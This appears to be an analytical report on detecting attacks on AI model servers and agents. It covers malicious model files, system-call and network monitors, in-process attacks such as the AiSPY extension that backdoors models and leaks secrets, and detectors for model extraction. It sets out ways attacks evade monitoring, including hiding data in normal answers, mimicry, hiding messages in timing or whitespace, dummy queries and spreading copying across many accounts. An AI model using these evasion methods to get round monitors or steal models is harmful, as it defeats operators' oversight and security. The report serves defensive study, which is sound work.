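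The 41 models did things that system-call monitors record well. Thirty started programs or ran code outside normal model operations, 14 opened remote-control or other outbound connections, and some did both. Nineteen did nothing harmful until they were run, so a monitor that watched only loading would have missed them. MOAT's scan of the hub covered only loading, so its count of 23 may be too low. DynaHug also covers only loading, and it accepts only PyTorch files. It could load 9 of the 41 models, but 4 of those acted only when run, so it could have caught at most 5.

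Nobody knows how many malicious models the scans missed. To get some idea, Ali and Case ran the file-inspecting scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565, but a manual check confirmed only 8 of these as malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. Two of the others crashed before their payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file and did nothing else.

In another check, they used GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, to review the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. It found one that ran a system command, and it also raised some false alarms. They added a 195th pattern to cover that command, and the model is among the 41. MOAT had no comparable check of the models it passed, and its scan left out nearly 11,000 files that needed packages the researchers had not installed.

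### General-purpose monitors

Most companies that monitor their servers use general security tools rather than model scanners. One example is Falco, an open-source monitor that checks system calls against a set of rules. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested Falco and several other detectors on attacks in which a compromised AI agent corrupted its own memory, instructions or configuration. These agents use a language model to carry out tasks on the user's own machine by running commands and editing files.

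Falco flagged 43 of 55 attacks (78%), but also 21 of 60 normal runs (35%). If one run in a thousand were an attack, Falco would raise about 450 false alarms for each attack it caught. The rates are rough because the 60 normal runs were 20 tasks, each run three times.

The other general detectors also raised many false alarms. AIDE, which compares files before and after a run, flagged 52 of the 55 attacks and 32 of the 60 normal runs. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of six system calls, flagged all 55 attacks and 58 of the 60 normal runs. Narrower methods that looked at the size and timing of file changes raised fewer false alarms, but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. The one with the fewest false alarms flagged 3 of the 60 normal runs and 15 of the 23 attacks.

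All of Falco's and AIDE's false alarms came from runs in which the agent legitimately updated its own files. The tools correctly detected the changes but could not distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

These rates for agents do not apply directly to model servers. An agent edits files and runs commands as part of its job, while a server that has finished loading mostly repeats the same few system calls, so Falco would probably raise fewer false alarms on a server.

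Monitoring also worked in tests on another kind of predictable software, serverless functions, which are small programs that a cloud provider starts when a request or other event arrives. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) describes a detector that learned each application's normal behaviour from the provider's own logs. It caught every simulated attack on two test applications, with a false alarm rate of 0.003. These were ordinary applications rather than model servers, and the researchers chose the attacks.

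### The 94% figure for serverless machine learning

*Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, Serverless AI Shield, detects 94.2% of "known attack patterns" against models that run as serverless functions, with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. The system checks packages and model signatures before deployment, inspects requests while the function runs, and keeps logs for later analysis. System-call monitoring is at most a small part of it.

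Pathade and colleagues' evaluation used synthetic attacks in a laboratory, simulated production workloads and exercises with professional penetration testers. They give results for twelve categories of attack but describe only six of the results as detection rates. These range from 89.4% for poisoned training data to 96.3% for attacks that exploit a function's slow first start. The other six are two "prevention" rates, three measures of accuracy and one of "effectiveness". Preventing an attack is different from detecting one, and a scanner can be highly accurate while missing many attacks if most of the items it examines are harmless.

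The unweighted average of the twelve figures is 93.7%, and the average of the six detection rates is about the same. A weighted average could come to 94.2%, but the study does not give the number of attacks in each category or explain how it combined the results. It also tested the system on the attack categories the same researchers had identified earlier. The 94.2% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the system would catch an attack and should not be compared with the counts for ModelShield or MOAT.

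### Scanning files and watching live servers

All the results for ModelShield, MOAT and DynaHug come from scanning files before use. The agent study analysed recordings of test runs, and the 2024 serverless study used a testbed with simulated users. Pathade and colleagues describe two live deployments. In one, at a financial company, they say the system blocked attempts to copy a model within 50 queries, but they do not say how many attempts there were or how many went unnoticed. The attack on the LMDeploy honeypot was detected on a live machine, but it was a single attack on a decoy.

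ModelShield scans each model in a median of 12.3 seconds using an artificial input, so it can miss a payload that waits for a certain date or phrase. It could also miss code that depends on the serving software, such as a hostile chat template in SGLang, because it doesn't call the server's reranking function or support the GGUF format.

Almost any outside connection is suspicious during a scan, but a live server accepts connections all day. MOAT's signals mark the beginning and end of one operation at a time, while a busy server may load data, run the model and answer several users at once. MOAT's lists would probably need new entries for the server's own activity, and each addition could give an attacker something to imitate.

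Speed is another obstacle to live monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues suggest replacing MOAT's ptrace with a faster tracer for this use, but they built and tested only the scanner. ModelShield already uses eBPF, but Ali and Case measured how long it takes to scan a file, not how much it would slow a server.

Live monitoring is still necessary because many attacks do not arrive in a model file. Scanning models would not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages or an exploit of vLLM's video flaw.

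## Why do attacks that stay inside the process escape those monitors?

Even a fast live monitor trained on every published attack would judge a serving process only by its trace. If an attack leaves the same trace as ordinary work, no rule or classifier can distinguish the two from the trace alone. A short statistical argument makes this precise and extends it to attacks whose traces differ slightly from ordinary ones.

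### A limit on every monitor

Traces vary from one request to the next, so ordinary work has a probability distribution over traces, here called P. A particular attack has its own distribution, Q. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives the standard definition of the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Here an event is any set of traces, A:

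total variation distance = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of traces A

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no traces in common. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible trace. *A Finite Block Length Achievability Bound for Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2018) uses this formula for a sender who wants to hide that a transmission is taking place. An attacker inside a serving process similarly aims to keep the distance small.

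Any monitor, however complicated, sorts traces into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Let A be the set that raises an alarm. The detection rate is then Q(A) and the false-positive rate is P(A), and by definition these cannot differ by more than the distance. So:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving AI agents, states this bound for any check based on only part of what a program did, and applies it to everything the monitor receives, including any reference records it uses for comparison.

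As a made-up example, suppose a monitor records only how many system calls each request causes.

| System calls | Ordinary requests | Requests during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 58% |
| 6 | 39% | 39% |
| 7 | 1% | 3% |

The differences are 2, 0 and 2 percentage points, and half their sum is 2 points, so the distance is 0.02. If the monitor raises an alarm at seven calls, its false-positive rate is 1% and its detection rate is 3%. By the bound, no monitor with this trace and this false-positive rate can have a higher detection rate.

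A monitor can also do worse than the bound. If the attack instead raised the frequency of some common pattern from 50% to 52%, the distance would again be 0.02, but a monitor limited to 1% false positives would detect only 1.04% of attack requests. The bound is still exact for the sum of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) gives the classical result that the smallest possible sum is 1 minus the distance, which is 98% for a distance of 0.02.

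If the traces are identical, the distance is zero and the detection rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate. To catch 90% of attacks, the monitor would have to flag at least 90% of harmless requests, which is no better than flagging requests at random.

The distance depends on the attack and on what the monitor records, so a more detailed trace can sometimes increase it, but a better classifier cannot. DynaHug, for example, missed far fewer malicious models once it counted system calls instead of only noting which ones occurred. Because the distance varies by attack, the same monitor may catch almost every reverse shell but almost no changes to a model's weights.

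### When small differences add up

A monitor that combines data from many requests can do better than one that evaluates each request separately. In the example above, 1,000 ordinary requests would include about 10 with seven system calls, while 1,000 requests during the attack would include about 30. If the requests were independent, an alarm at 19 or more such requests would catch about 99% of attacks of this length, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

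Such evidence can grow only at a limited rate. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses the fact that the distance for a group of independent observations is at most the sum of their separate distances. Ten independent requests at 0.02 each therefore have a combined distance of at most 0.2, so a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate could detect at most 21% of attacks. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to AI-written essays, cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/d² samples, where d is the distance. For a distance of 0.02, that is roughly 2,500 samples, and halving the distance would quadruple the number.

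Accumulating requests cannot help if the distance is exactly zero, and it has practical limits even when the distance is larger. An attack that affects only five requests never provides 1,000 samples. Requests in the same busy hour also tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. A software update could easily raise the share of seven-call requests from 1% to 3%, which would look just like the attack.

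### Why the traces look alike

In-process attacks keep the distance small because their harmful steps happen in memory, without involving the kernel. A model with altered weights does about as much arithmetic as before, since the number of multiplications depends mainly on the model's size and the length of the text.

Some difference may remain. For example, an altered model might give longer answers, which would cause more network writes. But ordinary answers range from a word to several pages, so a small change in average length would be hard to notice in any one request.

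Even less GPU activity is visible to the kernel, since NVIDIA's driver can submit work without a system call. *GPU Runtime Security*, an article by the security vendor Edera, points out that GPUs can also read and write the machine's main memory directly and exchange data with each other over dedicated links. The kernel does not handle these transfers, so they don't appear in a system-call trace. NVIDIA's own tools mostly report overall figures at intervals, such as how busy the GPU is, from which it is hard to tell which calculation it is doing. Edera has a commercial interest in the subject, but its account of the hardware broadly agrees with the research.

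A firewall can stop a model server from contacting unfamiliar addresses, but it has to let the server answer customers, and an attacker can be a customer. If the attacker hides stolen data in answers of normal length, the flow record shows an ordinary client receiving the usual number of bytes.

An experiment on embedded computers, which control machines and devices, shows how much detection can depend on an attack's side effects. *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection* (2015) tested a detector that learned how often a program normally made each system call. It caught every run of an attack that sent data over the web, because the attack added one `brk` call, which requests memory, and one `sendto` call. The study notes that the detector could not notice an attacker altering an image after the program had compressed it, because the system calls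 would stay the same.

### Mimicry and data-only attacks

Security researchers knew about this problem long before language-model servers existed. Detectors such as STIDE, which flags unfamiliar sequences of system calls, date from the 1990s. Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) introduced the mimicry attack, in which an intruder disguises harmful activity so that the detector classifies it as normal. They developed a framework for evaluating how well a detector resists such attacks, used it to defeat a published detector, and confirmed the result with a worked example.

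In 2004, *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* explained that a well-disguised attack leaves too little information in the trace for the detector to use. However, it suggested that real attacks would be harder to disguise, because the intrusions in its test data contained many sequences that never occurred in normal operation, and an attacker would have to hide every one of them.

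Researchers also tried recording a program's branches, the points where it chooses between two paths (*Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models*, 2018). At one stage in an example, a call that really opened a file went through 364 branches, while a dummy call, made only for show, went through 159. A system-call monitor would have recorded the same call in both cases. The researchers concede that an attacker could in theory imitate branches too, but they expect this to be much harder.

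A mimicry attacker still needs system calls, for example to open a file, and has to disguise them, whereas an in-process attacker has no such calls to disguise. In this respect, in-process attacks are closer to data-only attacks, which change a program's data but not the order in which it runs its instructions. For example, an attacker might change the stored value that records whether a user is an administrator. The program then runs its normal code and reaches the wrong decision.

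*Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu et al., 2005) showed that such attacks worked against widely used kinds of server, including web, file-transfer and remote-login servers. Many security experts had thought the attacks were rare in practice. Chen and colleagues predicted that attackers would have more reason to use them once defences against hijacking a program's instructions improved. Chong (2025) reviewed the field in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* and concluded that these attacks can do as much damage as hijacking, and that defenders have still not dealt with them adequately.

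A model's weights are data of this kind, and they determine nearly everything the model does. An attacker who gains administrator status on an ordinary file server still has to request files to benefit from it, and a monitor may notice those requests. Changing a model's weights changes its answers, which may be all the attacker wants, so there may be no further requests for a monitor to notice.

### AiSPY, a malicious runtime extension

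The most direct evidence about machine learning software comes from AiSPY, a malicious runtime extension that Rahaman and colleagues described in July 2026. Such an extension's access to a model depends on the runtime. In the training mode of the widely used open-source ONNX Runtime, an extension can read and change the weights and the updates that training applies to them. An extension to TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference engine, receives only the inputs it declares. Neither extension needs administrator rights.

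AiSPY avoids actions that outside monitors could detect because, as Rahaman and colleagues reason, being caught once would defeat the purpose of an attack meant to persist. It sends information out through the model's weights or answers, which an operator cannot block without shutting down the product.

In tests on 19 combinations of language model and dataset, AiSPY leaked the model's training settings, such as the learning rate, without any errors. It also raised the success rate of backdoors planted in image classifiers with a single poisoned training image from at most 3.2% to 92–98%.

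Most of these experiments concern training rather than serving. The closest to serving used a TensorRT extension to change an image classifier's answer when the input contained a trigger, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time in one test. The stored model file did not change, so comparing it with a known good copy would not have revealed the attack. The leaked secrets were also small. The one hidden in a model's weights was 14 bits long, so that result does not show that an attacker could leak a whole model the same way.

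Rahaman and colleagues tried several kinds of tool on AiSPY and the models it had altered.

| What the tool examined | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The extension's program files | ClamAV, LOKI, CAPA, Malcat and YARA | Some generic traits, but nothing identified as malicious |
| The structure of the exported model | Netron | Clean and attacked versions looked identical, with 49 operations each |
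| The behaviour of language models | BAIT, a backdoor scanner | All six backdoored models scored below the alarm threshold |
| Activity statistics for each layer of a running model | A trained classifier | No better than chance |

The first result is weaker than it looks because the researchers ran more than 12,000 YARA rules but found no public rule written for this type of attack. They acknowledge that the test shows a gap in the rules and doesn't measure what the scanners could do with a suitable one.

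BAIT's result depends partly on its threshold of 0.85. One backdoored model scored 0.785, below the threshold but well above the 0.463 of its clean version. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught three of the six backdoored models but also flagged one of the six clean ones.

The last test in the table is the most relevant to live monitoring. Rahaman and colleagues recorded 150 runs with AiSPY active and 150 without, measuring how long each layer of the model took and summarising its internal values, for example by their average. A classifier using these statistics had an AUC of 0.492. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance. The statistics did not help even though they came from inside the model, which a system-call monitor cannot observe. However, the test used only 300 runs and one type of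 classifier, so a more detailed record might still work.

Rahaman and colleagues do not report testing AiSPY against Falco, an eBPF tracer or any other tool that monitors the host's system calls or network connections live. The argument that such monitors would miss AiSPY is therefore based on its design, not on a measurement.

The design makes a strong but incomplete case that these attacks escape the monitors. The researchers report that one version that tampered with a running model's answers added about 2–5 milliseconds per input. A monitor that times requests might notice this delay over many requests. Another version, which damages a model's weights, saves a 200-byte file during training and reads it when the model goes into service. A monitor such as MOAT, which has a strict list of permitted files, could flag this file access.

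Researchers could measure the distance directly by sending the same requests to a server with and without the extension, recording the traces, and training a classifier to separate them. If the classifier caught 30% of the attack traces in a large fresh sample and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the distance would be at least about 0.25. If it did no better than chance, that would be evidence of a small distance, though a better classifier might still find a difference.

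### What kernel-level evidence misses in AI agents

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 AI agent sessions, each in its own container. They kept each session's system calls, agent transcript and list of available tools, and compared ten detectors on 12 types of attack.

The study lists three attacks that neither the system calls nor the application records can reveal: a tool that returns false or manipulated content, messages hidden in the timing between calls, and messages hidden in blank spaces in text. The tool's false content passes through the same calls as genuine content. King and colleagues say that catching these attacks would take additional sensors, such as a classifier that reads the tools' output or a monitor that analyses timing. A model server has similar blind spots, because hostile code inside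 it could alter an answer's content, timing or spacing.

For other attacks, the value of the system-call trace varied widely. The table gives the average AUC of the ten detectors for four types.

| Attack | System calls only | Application records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking secrets through log files | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.970 |
| Tampering with audit logs | 0.932 | 0.608 | 0.954 |
| Planting instructions in documents the agent looks up | 0.703 | 0.906 | 0.927 |
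| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.701 | 0.687 | 0.834 |

Monitoring system calls detected attacks well when they involved reading and writing files, but much less well when they worked through text. King and colleagues attribute the weak result for planted instructions to the fact that the attack affects only text. The AUC of 0.70 is still better than chance, perhaps because a misled agent uses its tools differently. A monitor would see no such change on a model server that only returns text.

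The study's definition of an attack also favours detection. A session counted as an attack only if the recorded evidence showed that the attack had taken effect. Most other sessions with planted attacks counted as harmless, and the researchers left out a few ambiguous ones. When they counted all planted attacks, including those the agent never triggered, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.18. The definition is reasonable for a study of successful attacks on agents, but an attack that left no evidence could not be counted as a success.

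### Do attackers eventually have to do something visible?

One objection is that a hidden attack is of little use unless it leads to something a monitor can see. A thief has to move the stolen data, and an intruder who wants to control other machines has to connect to them. There is good evidence for this. The attackers in the LiteLLM case read key files and sent them to an unfamiliar domain. In the agent study, a language model trained to read system-call summaries reached an AUC of 0.922 on types of attack missing from its training data. In the 2015 study of embedded computers, an attack tailored to match normal operation could escape detection, but the researchers expected many real attackers to be unable to match normal operation so precisely.

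The objection holds for attackers who want something outside the process, such as passwords, money or control of the host. ModelShield and MOAT are designed to counter these attackers.

An attacker who wants to change a model's output can do so without leaving the serving process. If the attacker makes a bank's fraud model approve certain payments, or a coding assistant recommend an insecure library, the server sends the harmful answer as a normal response. The visible consequence is a fraudulent payment or a vulnerable program, which may appear months later in another organisation's records.

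An attacker who wants to steal a short secret, such as a password or a model's training settings, can collect it by sending queries from an ordinary account. The suspicious step, decoding the answers, happens on the attacker's own computer. Stealing a full set of weights this way is much harder because of their size.

Even when an attack cannot avoid a visible step, that step may come when the monitor cannot use it. It may be a routine package installation, or it may have happened on a different machine during training. A connection at the end of an attack could reveal a theft, but only once the data was leaving.

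Outside monitors still limit what an attacker can do. On a server with good network filtering and a strict list of permitted actions, hostile code cannot easily download new tools, explore the internal network or send out large files. These restrictions also give a patient attacker more reason to stay inside the process, much as Chen and colleagues predicted in 2005 for data-only attacks.

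## Can a provider tell from an account's queries that it is copying the model?

Requests sent to copy a model look ordinary from outside the serving process, so a provider has to examine the content of each account's queries and how they relate to one another. The number of queries is a poor guide, because a busy company may send as many as someone copying the model.

A provider can rarely tell from a single query that an account is copying its model. Attackers take their questions from sources such as Wikipedia, published reading tests and lists of medical topics, and an honest customer could send any of them. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many queries from one account, or across a stretch of traffic.

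### PRADA and the distances between images

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) presented *PRADA*, which they believed was the first general method for detecting the extraction of neural networks, and tested it on image classifiers. Attackers at the time often had only a few real images, so they made more by altering each one by a fixed amount, in a direction that would reveal where the model's answer changes. The altered images therefore tend to lie at a few fixed distances from earlier ones, and PRADA looks for this regularity.

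For each new image, PRADA notes the class that the model assigned, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. It then measures the distance to the closest stored image from the same client with the same class, and adds this distance to a list. To save memory, it stores the new image only if the distance is large enough. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W:

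W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their mean, and aᵢ are constants based on the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution, or bell curve. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances do not look normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold the operator sets.

Juuti and colleagues expected honest queries to pass PRADA's check because the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is roughly normally distributed. This result does not strictly apply, since PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier image rather than to a random one, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from experiments.

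In those tests, on a model that recognizes handwritten digits, PRADA had no false positives and detected one attack after 120 queries, the first 100 of which were unaltered images. PRADA needed 5,560 queries to detect another attack, which copies the model slowly and sends random images for its first 5,000 queries.

A model that recognises traffic signs was harder to protect. With the threshold low enough to avoid all false positives, PRADA missed an attack that altered images in larger steps, because the resulting distances happened to look normal. A higher threshold caught this attack after 440 queries, but it also produced many false positives when an honest client behaved like a self-driving car, sending repeated pictures of the same sign as it approached.

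Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how PRADA works and adds dummy queries to make the distances look normal. They calculated that this would take about three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. One attack would need 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. These figures are lower bounds, because they simulated the distances without producing images that had them, and several simple ways of producing such images failed. They acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by dividing the queries among enough clients.

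Later attacks did not need dummy queries. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) copied image classifiers without real images, by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it using the partly trained copy. PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images tested, perhaps because the distances between them were too small. It also took about 33 hours to process them, or roughly 2.5 images a second.

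Attackers can also query the model with ordinary photographs from another collection. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PRADA against this method in *D-ADD*, with the false-positive rate set at 5%. On a model trained to recognise ten kinds of object, PRADA missed about 96% of the malicious queries, no better than flagging queries at random. It missed only 18% on a model that classifies flowers, where the attacker's photographs showed indoor scenes. Unaltered photographs have no artificial spacing, so PRADA has little to detect unless the two collections differ in some other way.

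### Why the image methods transfer poorly to text

SEAT, a detector that Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published in 2021, uses a neural network trained to recognise similar images. It counts the pairs of similar queries from each account and flags accounts that have too many. In its original tests on images, it flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

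*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, published in June 2026, tested both methods on text, keeping the original scoring rules where possible. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users. Each method flagged attackers about as often as honest users, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether an account was an attacker.

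In these tests, an attacker copying a language model usually sends many different natural sentences, which have neither the regular distances that PRADA detects nor the near-duplicates that SEAT detects. None of these attacks works by changing one input in small, measured steps. PRADA also compares each query only with earlier queries that received the same class, but a chatbot's answers don't fall into a fixed set of classes.

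### Comparing a window of traffic with honest traffic

The June 2026 detector tests whether a window of 1,500 queries, as a group, differs from the provider's past honest traffic. It does not look for signs of a particular attack. The queries can come from one account or many.

A small language model first converts each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that queries on similar subjects have similar vectors. The detector then compares the window with a batch of 1,500 honest queries using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The statistic relies on a similarity function, which is near 1 for two almost identical vectors and near 0 for two very different ones:

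MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window and the honest batch come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the score is about zero. Suppose an account asks almost entirely about medicine, so its queries have an average similarity of 0.40 to each other. If the average is 0.30 within the honest batch and 0.30 between the two groups, the score is 0.40 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

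The detector's threshold can be set without any examples of attacks. The detector scores 1,000 pairs of honest batches by comparing the two batches in each pair, and uses the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. This should give a false-positive rate of about 5%, and the measured rate was 5.3% when the detector compared each window with one honest batch. By default, the detector averages the scores from comparisons with 20 honest batches, which removes much of the random variation and lowers the false-positive rate to 0.3%.

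The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack queries and honest queries. The attacks included self-generated medical questions, reading-test questions in a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The researchers also adapted six other methods to the same task, including PRADA and SEAT. Of the other four, Mahalanobis measures how far queries lie from the centre of honest traffic, and DATE checks for unusual text. Pseudo-energy measures how well queries fit clusters of honest ones, and CAP measures how widely the queries range. The table gives the share of windows that each method flagged.

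| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | 25% attack queries | All attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
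| CAP, adapted | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD had by far the fewest false positives, and no other method detected more attacks when attack queries made up at least 10% of the window. At 5%, Mahalanobis detected more attacks than MMD but also flagged one in seven windows of honest queries. The study did not compare the methods at equal false-positive rates, so it is unclear which would be better at 5%.

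The averages combine attacks with very different detection rates. With 5% attack queries, MMD caught every window that contained the templated questions, but 4% of windows in two of the Wikipedia-based tests, where the attacker's text closely resembled the honest queries. Detection also depended heavily on window size. On five of the pairs, again with 5% attack queries, the detection rate was 74.4% for windows of 1,500 queries and 1.2% for windows of 100. An account that sends 20 queries a day would take 75 days to fill the larger window. An account copying the model faster would fill it early in the attack, since 1,500 queries is 3% of the 50,000 that Zhang and colleagues imagined for cloning a legal-advice service.

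The study's main weakness is its honest traffic. In 13 of the 14 pairs, the honest queries came from standard research datasets, such as film reviews or news articles, and only the medical pair used real conversations with a chatbot. Customers of a general-purpose model ask about many subjects, and their interests change over time.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested an MMD detector of this kind on weekly windows of real ChatGPT conversations. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 11.6%. The detector caught 60% of campaigns that used generated mathematics problems, 32% of those that used programming tasks, and 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions. These campaigns were spread over 50 accounts, so the detection rates do not apply directly to copying from a single account. The false alarms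 are a more general problem, because ordinary users' queries also cluster, for example when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems. A threshold based on past weeks may not allow for the next cluster.

The detector also depends on reference data drawn from honest past traffic. The June study tested this by mixing attack queries into that data. With 1% contamination, detection of windows with 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 10% contamination, the detector flagged 93.9% of honest windows and none of the windows in which 10% of queries were attacks. Because the reference data contained 10% attack queries, traffic without them looked abnormal. A provider that updates its reference data automatically could end up in this state if a copyist went unnoticed for long enough.

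### Detectors tested against attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a detector can choose queries to avoid it. The June study tested two ways of doing this against a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. The attacker either penalised candidate queries that raised the MMD score or picked those closest to honest traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% with the first method and 78% with the second. At 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The copies' accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. This was one attack on one simple task, and the researchers note that stronger attackers could paraphrase their queries or choose from a larger pool.

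Mei and colleagues built a detector for image classifiers that uses the model's internal representation of each image. For every class, it stores the mean and spread of these representations in the training data. It keeps the latest 16 to 64 queries from each account, groups them by predicted class, and measures how far each group's mean and spread are from the stored values. If the total distance is too high, the account receives random labels instead of real answers.

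With the false-positive rate set at 5%, this detector missed fewer than 5% of malicious queries on all five models tested. When honest users sent images from a different source than the training data, it missed at most 6%.

Mei and colleagues then tested attackers who mixed in some images like those the model was trained on. In one test, an attacker had 5,000 such images and added a larger number of unrelated ones. The resulting copy was 89% accurate without the defence and 27% accurate with it. A copy trained on only the 5,000 realistic images was 70% accurate, so an attacker who left out the unrelated images could still get a fairly good copy despite the defence.

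This approach assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. That assumption is reasonable for a model that only classifies flowers, but much less reasonable for a general-purpose language model, whose training data covers almost any subject that an honest user or an attacker might ask about.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence for language models that tolerates a much less accurate detector. The detector gives each query a suspicion score that starts at 0.20. A query of at least eight tokens gets another 0.15, and words such as "define", "explain" and "which" can add as much as 0.15 more. The number of queries in the session, relative to an assumed budget, adds at most 0.35. The defence starts when the score exceeds 0.6.

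These numbers make the detector easy to trigger. With an assumed budget of 1,000 queries, any question of eight or more tokens exceeds the threshold after about 360 queries in a session, whatever its topic, so a student revising for an exam could trigger it.

The consequences for the student are small, however, because the server still gives its normal answer and only adds a sentence mentioning an obscure related topic, such as a discarded medical theory. Some attackers choose their next questions from names that appear in earlier answers, so they may ask about these topics and waste queries on facts of little use to the copy. In tests on medicine, finance and law, the added sentences reduced the agreement between the copy and the original by 6.2% on average, without making answers less accurate for honest users. This modest effect is weaker against attackers who choose their questions in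 other ways. Dai and Dong note that an attacker can delay the defence by dividing the queries among several sessions.

### How many flagged accounts are really copying?

Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts are copying its model. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 95 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 honest accounts. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,094 flagged accounts would be copying the model.

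If the provider automatically blocked every flagged account, it would cut off about 105 honest customers for each one copying the model. Reviewing the accounts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours. If the provider checked weekly and each check were independent, an honest account would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the same unusual accounts would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer customers would be affected, but each of them more often.

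Some of the honest accounts that a detector flags would be valuable customers. Companies often test a model on a large set of standard questions before they buy, and people copying a model use similar sets. Khilar simulated honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts. These groups set off Khilar's detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. An evaluation differs from a theft in what the customer later does with the answers, which the provider cannot tell from the queries.

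For half of the flagged accounts to be copying the model, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one honest account in 10,500. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence would take a test of about 32,000 honest accounts, even if the detector raised no false alarms. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients for their main test, and the June study used 2,100 honest windows, many of which shared queries. Even if the 0.3% rate in that study held for real traffic, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms among a million accounts.

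A provider can still use such a detector to decide which accounts to examine further. Suppose it applies a second check, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, to the 10,094 flagged accounts. If the two checks make independent mistakes, about 86 copyists and 100 honest accounts remain, few enough to review by hand. But if both checks look at queries, a customer running a benchmark would probably be flagged by both. The second check should therefore use other evidence, such as payment details or the customer's own explanation.

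## What if the copying is spread over many accounts or made to look ordinary?

A company that wants to copy a model can divide its queries among thousands of accounts, so no single account sends enough to stand out. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

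That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which is very little data for a detector that judges each account separately. The June 2026 detector needs 1,500 queries to fill its window, and PRADA needed 5,560 to detect one slow attack. Anthropic does not give the period, but over three months 670 exchanges would be about seven a day, which many honest users exceed.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. By contrast, one proxy service, which resells access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. Some of its accounts may have sent only a few queries for the copyist. When Anthropic banned an account, the service opened another.

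### How Anthropic linked the accounts

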